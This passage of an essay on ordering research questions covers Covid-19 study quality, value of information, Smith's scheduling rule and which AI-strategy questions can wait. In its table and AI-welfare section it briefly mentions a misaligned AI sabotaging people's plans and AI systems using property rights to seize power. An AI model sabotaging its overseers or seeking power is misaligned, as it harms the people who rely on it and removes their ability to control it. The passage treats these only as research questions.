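Much of this gap came from how new the disease was, not from carelessness. The case series differed most in whether researchers had followed patients for long enough, which they had in 57% of the Covid-19 papers and 97% of the earlier ones. That difference accounts for about 0.4 of the one-point gap. In the spring of 2020, nobody could have followed Covid-19 patients for a year.

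*Following the science?* compares Covid-19 papers with other papers that four leading medical journals published during the same few months. It rates 33% of the Covid-19 papers as having a low risk of bias, against 73% of the others. One advantage of this comparison is that the same editors handled both groups at the same time. But it compares a new disease with established ones, and researchers usually begin on a new disease with small, simple studies.

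Smith, DeVito and colleagues (2023) criticise Jung and colleagues for not allowing for such differences in *Estimating the effect of COVID-19 on trial design characteristics*. They compared the registered plans of 818 drug trials for Covid-19 with those of 844 from before the pandemic. The Covid-19 trials were more likely to have a control group (87% against 75%) and to assign patients at random (82% against 70%). This advantage vanished, and in some analyses reversed, when they compared the Covid-19 trials with earlier trials for similar conditions, such as pneumonia and flu. The Covid-19 trials were also less likely to blind anyone to who was getting which treatment (45% against 61%). Smith and colleagues call their findings inconclusive, and registered plans don't show how well the trials were carried out.

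The newest comparison, *The Methodological Quality of Case Series Published Early vs. Late* (Alsawaf, Firwana and colleagues, 2025), found hardly any difference in quality between 81 reports from the first year of the pandemic and 158 later ones on long Covid. Alsawaf and colleagues had expected the early reports to be worse. The only significant difference was in follow-up, which was long enough in 91% of the early reports and all the later ones. The later reports had to have long follow-up, because nobody counts as having long Covid until the symptoms have lasted for some time. Jung and colleagues used the same checklist for case series but found adequate follow-up in only 57% of early reports, so the scores depend a good deal on which papers people choose and who marks them.

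Early COVID-19 papers were probably somewhat worse on average, but it isn't clear how much of this was due to haste. RECOVERY's investigators saved time on approval and recruitment but still assigned patients at random. A funder in a hurry can likewise pay for more sites or faster approval, and should be more suspicious of plans that save time by leaving out the control group.

Competition may do more harm than deadlines. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied a public database of protein structures that includes objective measures of each structure's quality. The structures that looked most promising attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster and less well. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to publish first, which suggests that the race for credit caused it. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the poor structures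 deposited since 1971 would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

A published ranking of urgent questions could start races of this kind if everybody picked the question at the top. But a ranking that accounts for counterfactual dates would discourage such races. If four groups are already racing to answer a question, it will be answered soon, and a fifth group adds little however urgent the question is.

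A poor early answer can also mislead other researchers into doing unnecessary work. Early in the pandemic, people promoted the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine on very limited data. Jung and colleagues note that by 30 June 2020 a US register listed 230 Covid-19 trials involving the drug. Later studies failed to show that it helped. Some of those trials were needed to find that out, but surely not all 230.

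### There is always another deadline

Someone who never confuses urgency with importance might still never get round to the questions that can wait. The researcher in the earlier example put off a £5 million question, which would keep its value for a decade, to answer a £200,000 question that would expire within the year. If a new £200,000 question with a one-year deadline turned up every January, and every question took her a year, choosing by urgency would lead her to put off the £5 million question year after year.

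If she makes the same choice each January, she answers ten small questions, worth £2 million in total, and the £5 million question expires. If she spends any one of those years on the large question instead, the total is £6.8 million. Each postponement seems to lose nothing because she assumes she will answer the large question next year.

The fault lies in the assumption that someone will be free to work on the question within the decade. If nobody will be, the cost of delay is the whole £5 million, and the question isn't deferrable.

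If there is always another deadline, a researcher gains nothing by putting off the large question, because whichever year she gives to it, she must give up that year's small one. She might also fall ill or lose her funding in the meantime, so she should do the large question this year. Waiting makes sense only if she expects a quieter year. If no urgent question will turn up next January, waiting saves her £200,000, and she should wait as long as the chance that she never gets to the large question is below 4%.

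So people may well do what the objection describes, even though the calculation doesn't recommend it. For *Things to do today* (2010), 29 research and development engineers kept daily diaries of 878 planned tasks. They were more likely to complete a task if it was urgent, and also if it was less important. This doesn't prove they chose badly, since important tasks are often bigger and harder to finish in a day. But a long list of deferred questions might be neglected in a similar way.

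A distant deadline may not help much. Medical Xpress (2018) describes a second paper by Zhu, on how people react when a task is due a long time from now. They tend to think that the task must be harder, and become more likely to procrastinate or give up. If this holds for research, an institute that marks a question "due 2040" may be making it less attractive. It would do better to hire somebody to work on such questions and keep them off the urgent ones. (An institute that expects better-equipped researchers to take over its deferred questions has less need to do this, though it can't be certain of that help.)

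### Knowledge for its own sake

Nearly all the calculations so far give an answer value only if it changes a decision. But many people think it would be good to know how the seabed animals came to live there even if no minister ever uses the answer. This view is reasonable, and decision theory doesn't refute it. How much it affects the timing of research depends on exactly what people value.

If the aim is for humanity to find out at some point, a four-year delay loses almost nothing. If the aim is for people to have the knowledge, each year of delay is a further loss, as it is for patients waiting for a treatment. Suppose 50,000 people a year would enjoy learning how a group of animals evolved, mostly in school or from a documentary. If the study explaining it comes out four years late, 200,000 people will have missed it, and some of them will never come across it later.

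Others value the inquiry itself, including the satisfaction of working something out, and this could make some questions urgent that could otherwise wait. If AI systems are about to settle a famous mathematical problem, mathematicians may have only a few years left in which a person could be the first to solve it. How much they'd lose is debatable. People still enjoy chess although computers play it better, and students enjoy proving theorems that Euclid proved long ago. But being first matters to many researchers, and they can't be first once an AI has solved the problem.

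None of this automatically favours deferrable research, because urgent research can be interesting too. The biologist who finds out whether animals recover from mining will also learn how they feed, breed and move about. Doing the evolutionary study first is justified only if its extra interest outweighs the chance of a better decision about the mine. A philosopher choosing how to spend her own time can give that interest as much weight as she likes, but a government agency has less freedom when taxpayers have given it money to protect the seabed.

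The value of inquiry is a good reason to keep philosophy departments open, but it only weakly supports ignoring deadlines when someone must soon make an irreversible decision.

### When an early answer does harm

An early answer might also be worse than none. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that, on average, free information can't leave a rational person who decides alone worse off. She can always ignore what she learns and choose as she would have before, so she changes her choice only when she expects to do better. In the notation used earlier, E[max u(a, s)] is never less than max E[u(a, s)].

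Good's result assumes that the decision-maker knows how far to trust the information. In the 100/40 example, someone who follows the study that is right 65% of the time, believing it to be reliable, can expect 57.8, less than the 60 she would have got by ignoring it. A rushed study can do harm in this way, especially if the people who commissioned it feel obliged to act on it.

80,000 Hours gives a much worse example, Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968), which predicted imminent famine. Several governments took steps to limit population growth. Many Indian states required people to be sterilised to obtain water, electricity, ration cards or medical care, and China introduced its one-child policy. 80,000 Hours judges that the fears were wildly exaggerated and the measures unnecessary and often very harmful. It is hard to say how much of this was due to one book, as China's policy came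 more than a decade later. But the prediction of imminent disaster was a reason not to wait for better evidence. People who call a question urgent should therefore expect closer scrutiny if their own answer to it recommends something irreversible.

True and well-understood information can also do harm when more than one person hears it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed this in 1971 for people who insure one another. Suppose hail will destroy the harvest of one of two farmers, and each is equally likely to be hit. A harvest is worth 100, and the benefit each farmer gets from money is the square root of the amount. If they agree beforehand to share whatever survives, each will have 50, a benefit of about 7.1. Without the agreement, each has an even chance of 100 or nothing, an average benefit of 5.

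Now suppose a perfect forecast reveals, before the farmers sign, which of them will be hit. The lucky farmer no longer has a reason to sign, so one ends up with everything and the other with nothing. Before hearing the forecast, both farmers would have preferred not to have it, since it cuts what each can expect from 7.1 to 5 without changing how much grain there is. Good's argument fails here because a farmer who ignores the forecast can't make the other ignore it too.

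The same forecast would do no harm a day after they signed, and it might help if it gave the unlucky farmer time to harvest part of his crop early. If he could save more than about 17 of his 100, the forecast would be worth having even before they signed. Signing first would still be better, provided the insured farmer still bothered to save his crop. Genetic tests raise a similar problem, since people who learn that they won't get a disease have less reason to share its cost with those who will.

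A question like this is better answered after the agreement has been made. For instance, people who want rival countries to share the gains from AI might want a deal before anyone can predict which country will win. This applies only when an early answer would stop people from agreeing to share a risk, and few research questions are like that. It would apply to the mining study only if one party to a negotiation could learn from the results that it no longer needs the others.

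Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) covers a wider range of cases in which spreading true information can cause harm or enable someone to cause it, such as publishing the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus. Whether it is better to delay publication depends on what the people who could defend against the threat will do in the meantime. If they will have a vaccine in two years anyway, waiting until then to publish avoids exposing everyone for two years. If they won't start on a vaccine until they know about the danger, delaying publication only delays the vaccine.

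A researcher can often tell some people before others. Someone who finds a security flaw in a program commonly reports it to the company privately and publishes it some months later, so that the company has time to repair it before most attackers learn of it. This is much harder when many people need the answer, or when those who need it have to justify their decisions in public, as the minister would if she refused a mining licence.

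## Sorting and ordering a list of questions

An institute's list of research questions may have fifty entries with no figures attached. The steps below turn such a list into an order of work. The example is the seabed mining study, which takes two years and bears on a licence decision the minister will make in three years.

1. Name the decision that the answer could change, its date and the lead time. The minister decides in month 36 and her officials need nine months to act on a finding, so the study must report by month 27. If nobody can name a decision, a later piece of research or a group of people who would enjoy knowing the answer, the question goes to the bottom of the list.
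2. Estimate when the answer would come anyway. If another team will publish in month 20, the biologist would do better to ask that team for its early results and study something else.
3. Estimate the loss from delay. For a decision that people make repeatedly, this is an amount per month. For a decision that closes, it is a lump sum and a date. A question that better-equipped researchers will probably answer in time gets a lower figure.
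4. Estimate the research time and the chance of success, and multiply the loss from delay by that chance.
5. Split off the part that somebody needs soon. The minister needs to know whether the animals come back at all, but an account of which species return first can wait.
6. Check which other questions depend on it. If the mining study can't start without a survey of the undisturbed seabed, the survey has an even earlier deadline than the study.
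7. Set a date to review the entry, and write down any event that should bring the review forward, such as a change of government.

Rough estimates are usually enough. If one question loses £100,000 a month and another that takes as long to answer loses £2,000, a 50% error in either figure won't change their order. At ten minutes a question, a first attempt at all fifty takes a little over eight hours.

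In the fourth step, it matters how soon a failure would become obvious. Suppose a twelve-month project has a 50% chance of failing. If the researcher finds out only at the end, the project takes twelve months either way. If a one-month pilot would reveal the failure, the project takes 6.5 months on average, and everything below it on the list starts sooner.

### Smith's rule

With these estimates, a researcher can order the questions using a rule that W. E. Smith published in 1956 for jobs waiting for a machine. *Competitive Kill-and-Restart and Preemptive Strategies for Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling* (2022) traces the beginnings of machine scheduling to his work. The rule is to divide each job's value lost per day of delay by the number of days the job takes, and to do the jobs in order from the highest result to the lowest. *The Exact Robustness of Smith's Rule with Predicted Processing Times*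 (2026) states that an order minimises the total loss if and only if it follows this rule, with ties in any order.

Suppose a researcher has three questions. Question A loses 6 units of value for each month its answer is delayed and takes 6 months to answer. B loses 4 a month and takes 2 months, and C loses 9 a month and takes 12. Dividing monthly loss by months of work gives 1 for A, 2 for B and 0.75 for C, so she should answer B first, then A, then C. B loses 8 units by the time it is answered in month 2, A loses 48 by month 8, and C loses 180 by month 20, for a total of 236.

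If she ranks the questions by cost of delay alone, she does C, then A, then B, and loses 296. This is the worst of the six possible orders, because C, the longest question, delays the other two by a year.

Comparing two neighbours on the list, A and B, shows why the rule works. Doing A first delays B by six months, which loses 6 × 4 = 24 units of value. Doing B first delays A by two months, which loses 2 × 6 = 12. The order of these two doesn't affect when any other question is answered, so B should go first. Any order that breaks the rule contains at least one pair of neighbours like this, and swapping them reduces the total loss.

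Splitting a question can reduce the total loss more than reordering the list. Suppose the first four months of work on C would produce the part that most people are waiting for, which accounts for 7 of its 9 units a month, and the remaining eight months would produce the rest. The ratios of the two parts are 1.75 and 0.25, so the researcher should do B, the first part of C, A, and then the second part of C. The total loss falls by 74, from 236 to 162, whereas the best and worst orders of the original list differ by 60.

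### Where the rule fails

*Elements of Scheduling* (Lenstra and Shmoys, 2020) lists the default assumptions in scheduling problems. Every job is available from the start, has no deadline and doesn't depend on any other job. Once begun, a job isn't interrupted, and it takes the same time whenever it is done. Each of these assumptions is sometimes false for research.

Deadlines cause the most trouble. Suppose the answer to C is worth 150 if it comes by month 15 and nothing afterwards, while A and B are as before.

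| Order | Loss if C loses 9 a month | Loss if C is worth 150 until month 15 |
|---|---|---|
| B, A, C | 236 | 206 |
| A, B, C | 248 | 218 |
| B, C, A | 254 | 128 |
| A, C, B | 278 | 266 |
| C, B, A | 284 | 176 |
| C, A, B | 296 | 188 |

The order B, A, C was the best before, but now it loses 206 because C finishes five months late. B, C, A loses only 128. A simple way to find this order is to work backwards from the deadline. C must start by month 3, which leaves time to do B first but not A.

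If the researcher drops C, she loses 56 on A and B plus whatever C was worth, so she should let the deadline pass if the answer to C is worth less than 72. If people need two months to act on the answer, the real deadline is month 13, and to meet it she has to begin with C and accept a loss of 176.

The second step of the procedure, estimating when the answer would come anyway, can also take a question off the list. Suppose C again loses 9 a month, but another team will answer it in month 15. If our researcher does B and then A, the three questions lose 8 + 48 + 135 = 191, and she is free from month 8. If she does C straight after B to beat the other team, she finishes it a month before them, but the total loss rises to 254.

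A question can belong higher on the list because other questions depend on it, even if no decision is waiting for it. Foundational work is often in this position. Suppose question D takes one month and delaying it loses no value in itself, but answering it would cut the time C takes from twelve months to six. The rule would put D last, since its ratio is zero. But D and C together take seven months and lose 9 a month, a ratio of about 1.3, so the pair belongs ahead of A. The order B, D, C, A loses 179.

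Uncertain durations are less of a problem for someone working alone. Rothkopf showed that the rule still gives the lowest expected loss on one machine if we use each job's average duration. Bad estimates of those averages can still increase the loss. Suppose two questions each lose 4 a month and look as if they will take four months, but one takes eight and the other two. If the researcher starts with the longer one, the total loss is 72, compared with 48 in the other order.

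An average isn't enough when there is a deadline. In the order B, C, A, the answer to C comes one month before its deadline. If C might take two months longer than expected, the researcher would be safer starting with it, but B would then have to wait. On the figures above, she should start with C if the chance of that overrun is more than about one in three.

The guarantee for average durations doesn't extend to a team. *Generalizing the Kawaguchi-Kyan bound to stochastic parallel machine scheduling* (2018) reports that, with several machines and uncertain durations, the loss from following the rule can be any number of times larger than the smallest possible loss. An ordinary institute is unlikely to meet such extreme cases, but a director might still avoid putting everyone on projects that could overrun badly at the same time.

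New questions also keep arriving. *Competitive Kill-and-Restart and Preemptive Strategies for Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling* notes that finding the best order then becomes "strongly NP-hard", which means nobody knows a fast method that always finds it. This hardly matters for a short list, because a computer can compare all 40,320 orders of eight questions in moments. Not knowing which questions will arrive is a bigger problem.

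Suppose the researcher has spent one month on A when a new question appears that loses 10 a month and takes one month to answer. If she finishes A first, the new answer comes five months later and loses 50. If she answers the new question immediately, A comes one month later and loses 6. Even if she then needs two months to get back into A, the total loss from delaying A and C is 36, so she should still interrupt A. But if she did this every month, she couldn't expect to finish A.

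### Verdicts on particular fields

Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and Vaintrob have sorted several fields of AI strategy in this way, though without figures. They ask whether people will need the answer before AI greatly increases how much strategic research gets done. The table gives examples from five of the fields.

| Field | Worth asking now | Can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Which rules would help people manage weaker AI systems? | Which legal system would let people live alongside superintelligent agents? |
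| Deals with AI systems | Will AI systems be able to make deals before people want to make them? | Exactly what goals would make a misaligned AI accept a deal instead of sabotaging people's plans? |
| Acausal trade | Could it matter early on? | What do the detailed arguments imply we should do? |
| Space governance | Which concepts and coalitions would help later talks? | How should people divide up galaxies and enforce the division? |
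| AI welfare | When might AI systems matter morally, and which early decisions would be hard to reverse? | How exactly should companies respond to what AI systems report about themselves? |

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who can't communicate or affect each other, where each acts on a prediction of what the other will do. Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and Vaintrob tentatively doubt that arguments about it will change what anyone does in the next few years, and that seems right. They also expect no deals that matter for safety in the early period. This is easier to dispute because, as they say, it depends on background views they don't defend. If they are wrong about the date, the details in the right-hand column could suddenly become urgent, so this entry needs an early review.

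Space governance and AI welfare are more contested, because MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to start on both now.

### Space governance

Space governance covers who may use the resources of the Solar System and who may send missions beyond it. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so industry in space could eventually become far larger than industry on Earth. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that the first country or company to claim those resources could dominate the others without attacking anyone. They compare this to Russia, whose territory grew fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons. Other star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever arrives first could keep them indefinitely.

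The subject is urgent because people may not be able to settle it later. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025 that major new agreements on the use of space were likely by around 2027. They suggest restricting claims on resources, perhaps through rules that take effect only once an intelligence explosion has begun or the space economy has reached 1% of the size of Earth's. They would also like a treaty to require broad international consensus for missions beyond the Solar System. Few space lawyers pay attention to such missions, so a clause about them might meet little opposition.

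Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and Vaintrob expect people to make the main decisions after the early period, with much better advice. They'd still allow some work on concepts, coalitions and what might happen in the middle of the transition.

Governments were discussing space resources in 2026. *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) mentions a meeting on 24 September as the first of six planned. COPUOS is the United Nations Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space. A lawyer who can say something useful about asteroid mining within a few months may therefore be in time to influence the remaining meetings, but one who needs three years to develop a theory of property in space is probably too late.

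Other work in the committee is more modest. WAM's *UAE reaffirms commitment to international cooperation, space sustainability at UN* (2026) reports in November that a COPUOS expert group, whose mandate runs to 2028, is drafting two recommendations. One would give satellite operators designated contacts they can reach at any hour, and the other would improve the exchange of orbital data. These might prevent collisions, but they don't affect who may own an asteroid. WAM's *UAE reinforces its global presence to advance space sustainability* (2026) lists similarly general topics for the committee's June session, such as sustainability, climate and exploration. WAM is the Emirati news agency and focuses on what the UAE did, so it may well have left out more ambitious negotiations. Still, a major treaty by 2027 looks optimistic, and recommendations or agreed principles seem more likely.

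The two sides disagree less than their general positions suggest, because they are mostly talking about different questions. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the world isn't yet seriously considering how to allocate resources beyond the Solar System. For now, they want a rule against rushing, which someone can draft without knowing how to divide up galaxies. The two sides mainly disagree about whether such a rule would last.

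Suppose a lawyer could spend three months drafting a clause on missions beyond the Solar System. If there is a 30% chance that the talks produce an agreed text, a 10% chance that the text includes her clause, and a 20% chance that countries still obey it when such missions become possible, the clause has a 0.6% chance of mattering. Drafting it is a good use of her time if a lasting clause would be worth more than about 170 times what she could otherwise achieve in three months. If there is a 50% chance that a later treaty would achieve the same thing, the clause would have to be worth more than about 330 times as much.

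Those probabilities are invented, but they suggest that a few people should probably work on the clause and on asteroid mining while the talks last, because the stakes are as large as other star systems. The question of how to divide galaxies can wait. A sensible time to review this is after the last of the six meetings, when the lawyers will know whether there is any agreement.

### The moral status and welfare of AI

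An AI system has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. Nobody knows what would make a machine conscious, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to build vast numbers of AI systems without agreeing on whether any of them can feel anything. Even if people agreed on a theory of consciousness, they would still have to decide what counts as death for a being that can be copied and restored, and whether a thousand nearly identical copies have a thousand times the interests of one. If each copy had a vote, whichever system copied itself fastest would gain power.

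AI systems' reports about themselves may not help much, because companies have commercial reasons to shape them. Customers who want a companion will pay for an AI that seems to have feelings, but a company that wants to avoid awkward questions can train its systems to deny having any. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the possible result to factory-farmed chickens, which breeders have selected for fast growth and which have no say in it.

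They think the most important work for now is research on which AI rights would be desirable and under what conditions. Candidates include the rights to hold property, make contracts, sue people and permanently leave bad circumstances. They also suggest minimum standards for the design of sentient systems, such as the ability to express their interests accurately and refuse tasks for good reasons. But they don't want to grant as many rights as possible. Property and contract rights might give an AI less reason to seize power, but they might also make it easier to do so.

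Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and Vaintrob keep the questions about timing, decisions that would be hard to reverse, provisional precautions, and what the public will come to believe. They defer much of the detail, such as which ways of deploying an AI would improve its welfare, because they assume that large numbers of AI systems with moral status won't exist very soon. Much of this ordering depends on that assumption, which nobody can currently check.

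Some of these decisions are already being made. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying legal personhood to AI. In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users, partly in case the models have welfare to protect. This is close to the kind of detail that Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and Vaintrob would leave for later. But both the laws and the feature can be reversed, so neither is strong evidence that anyone needs a full theory of AI rights now.

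Estimating the value of information helps to separate questions that can wait from those that can't. Suppose we think there is a 5% chance that a kind of AI system matters morally, and that further research might change this to 2% or 20%. A precaution that costs 1 unit and would prevent 1,000 units of harm if the systems matter is worth taking at any probability above 0.1%. The research couldn't change that decision, so developers should take the precaution without waiting for the results. If the precaution costs 100 units, it is worth taking only above 10%, and the research could change the decision. Research on moral status is therefore most useful for decisions about expensive measures, such as paying AI systems or limiting how many of them people create, and about rights that would be hard to take back.

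The urgency also depends on how many AI systems will exist when the research is finished, which may be far more than exist today. Suppose the number that might matter morally doubles every year, and that research on how to treat them takes four years. If the research starts a year late, the fifth year's systems miss out, and there will be sixteen times as many of them as in the first year. By then, companies may also earn so much from the existing arrangements that they resist changing them, as the comparison with farming suggests.

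So there is a good case for starting some of the research now, as MacAskill and Moorhouse argue. The case is strongest for questions about what would be hard to undo, which Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and Vaintrob would keep anyway. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that society probably won't take the issue seriously in advance, so even drawing attention to it would be valuable. That is a stronger reason to write a few clear articles for officials than to work out now how a court should divide property between two copies of the same AI.

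### Two published lists

Researchers can practise on at least two existing lists. In *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, Karnofsky (2022) gives eleven questions about AI, such as how hard alignment will be and what the first very significant applications of AI will be. He chose them because good answers would let people use more money and talent productively. He estimated that fewer than 20 people had full-time jobs working on such questions.

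Convergence Analysis, a research group, published a much longer list in 2020. It covers AI, biotechnology, nuclear war, climate change and totalitarianism, among other subjects, and breaks each broad question into narrower ones. The group aimed to collect questions that explain why people who care about the long-term future choose different strategies, and some questions those people may not have noticed.

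| What the procedure needs | Karnofsky | Convergence Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The decision that the answer could change | Usually given | Mostly left to the reader |
| The date of the decision and the lead time | Not given | Not given for individual questions |
| When the answer would come anyway | Says how few people are working on it | Asks how neglect will change over time |
| Research time and chance of success | Suggests how researchers can test themselves | Not given |
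| Which questions depend on which | Mentioned in places | The main purpose of the list |

Karnofsky comes closest to giving a cost of delay. One of his questions is how funders who care about the long-term future should change their investments. He says these funders have tens of billions of dollars, and that an extra percentage point of return a year could easily be worth over $1 billion in ten years. That works out to about $8 million for each month of delay. If this question takes six months to answer, a question that takes two years should go first only if delaying it would lose more than about $33 million a month, assuming both are equally likely to be answered. His other questions may be worth far more, but he gives no figures for estimating what a month's delay would lose.

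He also suggests estimating the chance of success in stages. Someone curious about a question should first read enough to get started, then try working on it for a day. If that goes well, they should find four weeks and see whether they can do about 60 hours of focused work that makes progress. They should commit several months only if they can. He expects most people to stop early, having lost little time.

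Without dates, though, it is hard to know which of his questions were urgent in 2022. He asked, for example, what result in AI alignment would deserve a $1 billion prize. The lead time is long, because a funder would have to write the rules and researchers would then have to do the work, so an answer in 2022 might have led to results several years before an answer in 2026 could. He also asked about early applications of AI. By 2026, people could see without further research that coding and computer security were among them, so a forecast would have been most valuable before then.

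Convergence Analysis's list includes a branch on timing. Its questions cover when windows of opportunity might open and close, how well people can leave work to their successors, and whether those successors would act in ways their predecessors would endorse. Another is whether people would notice if they came to have more influence over the future than they have now. These are good questions, but Convergence Analysis doesn't apply them to the rest of the list. For example, a reader learns that the timing of work on nanotechnology matters, but not whether anyone needs an answer about nanotechnology before 2030.

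Someone who wanted to add dates could start with the questions about when AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology will reach various stages, since the deadlines for many of the other questions depend on the answers. These should go near the top, for the same reason that question D moved up the researcher's list, but only if research can narrow the range of dates. Toby Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years. If another year of forecasting would only narrow it to 4 to 90, the institute should spend that year on questions that matter whichever date is right.
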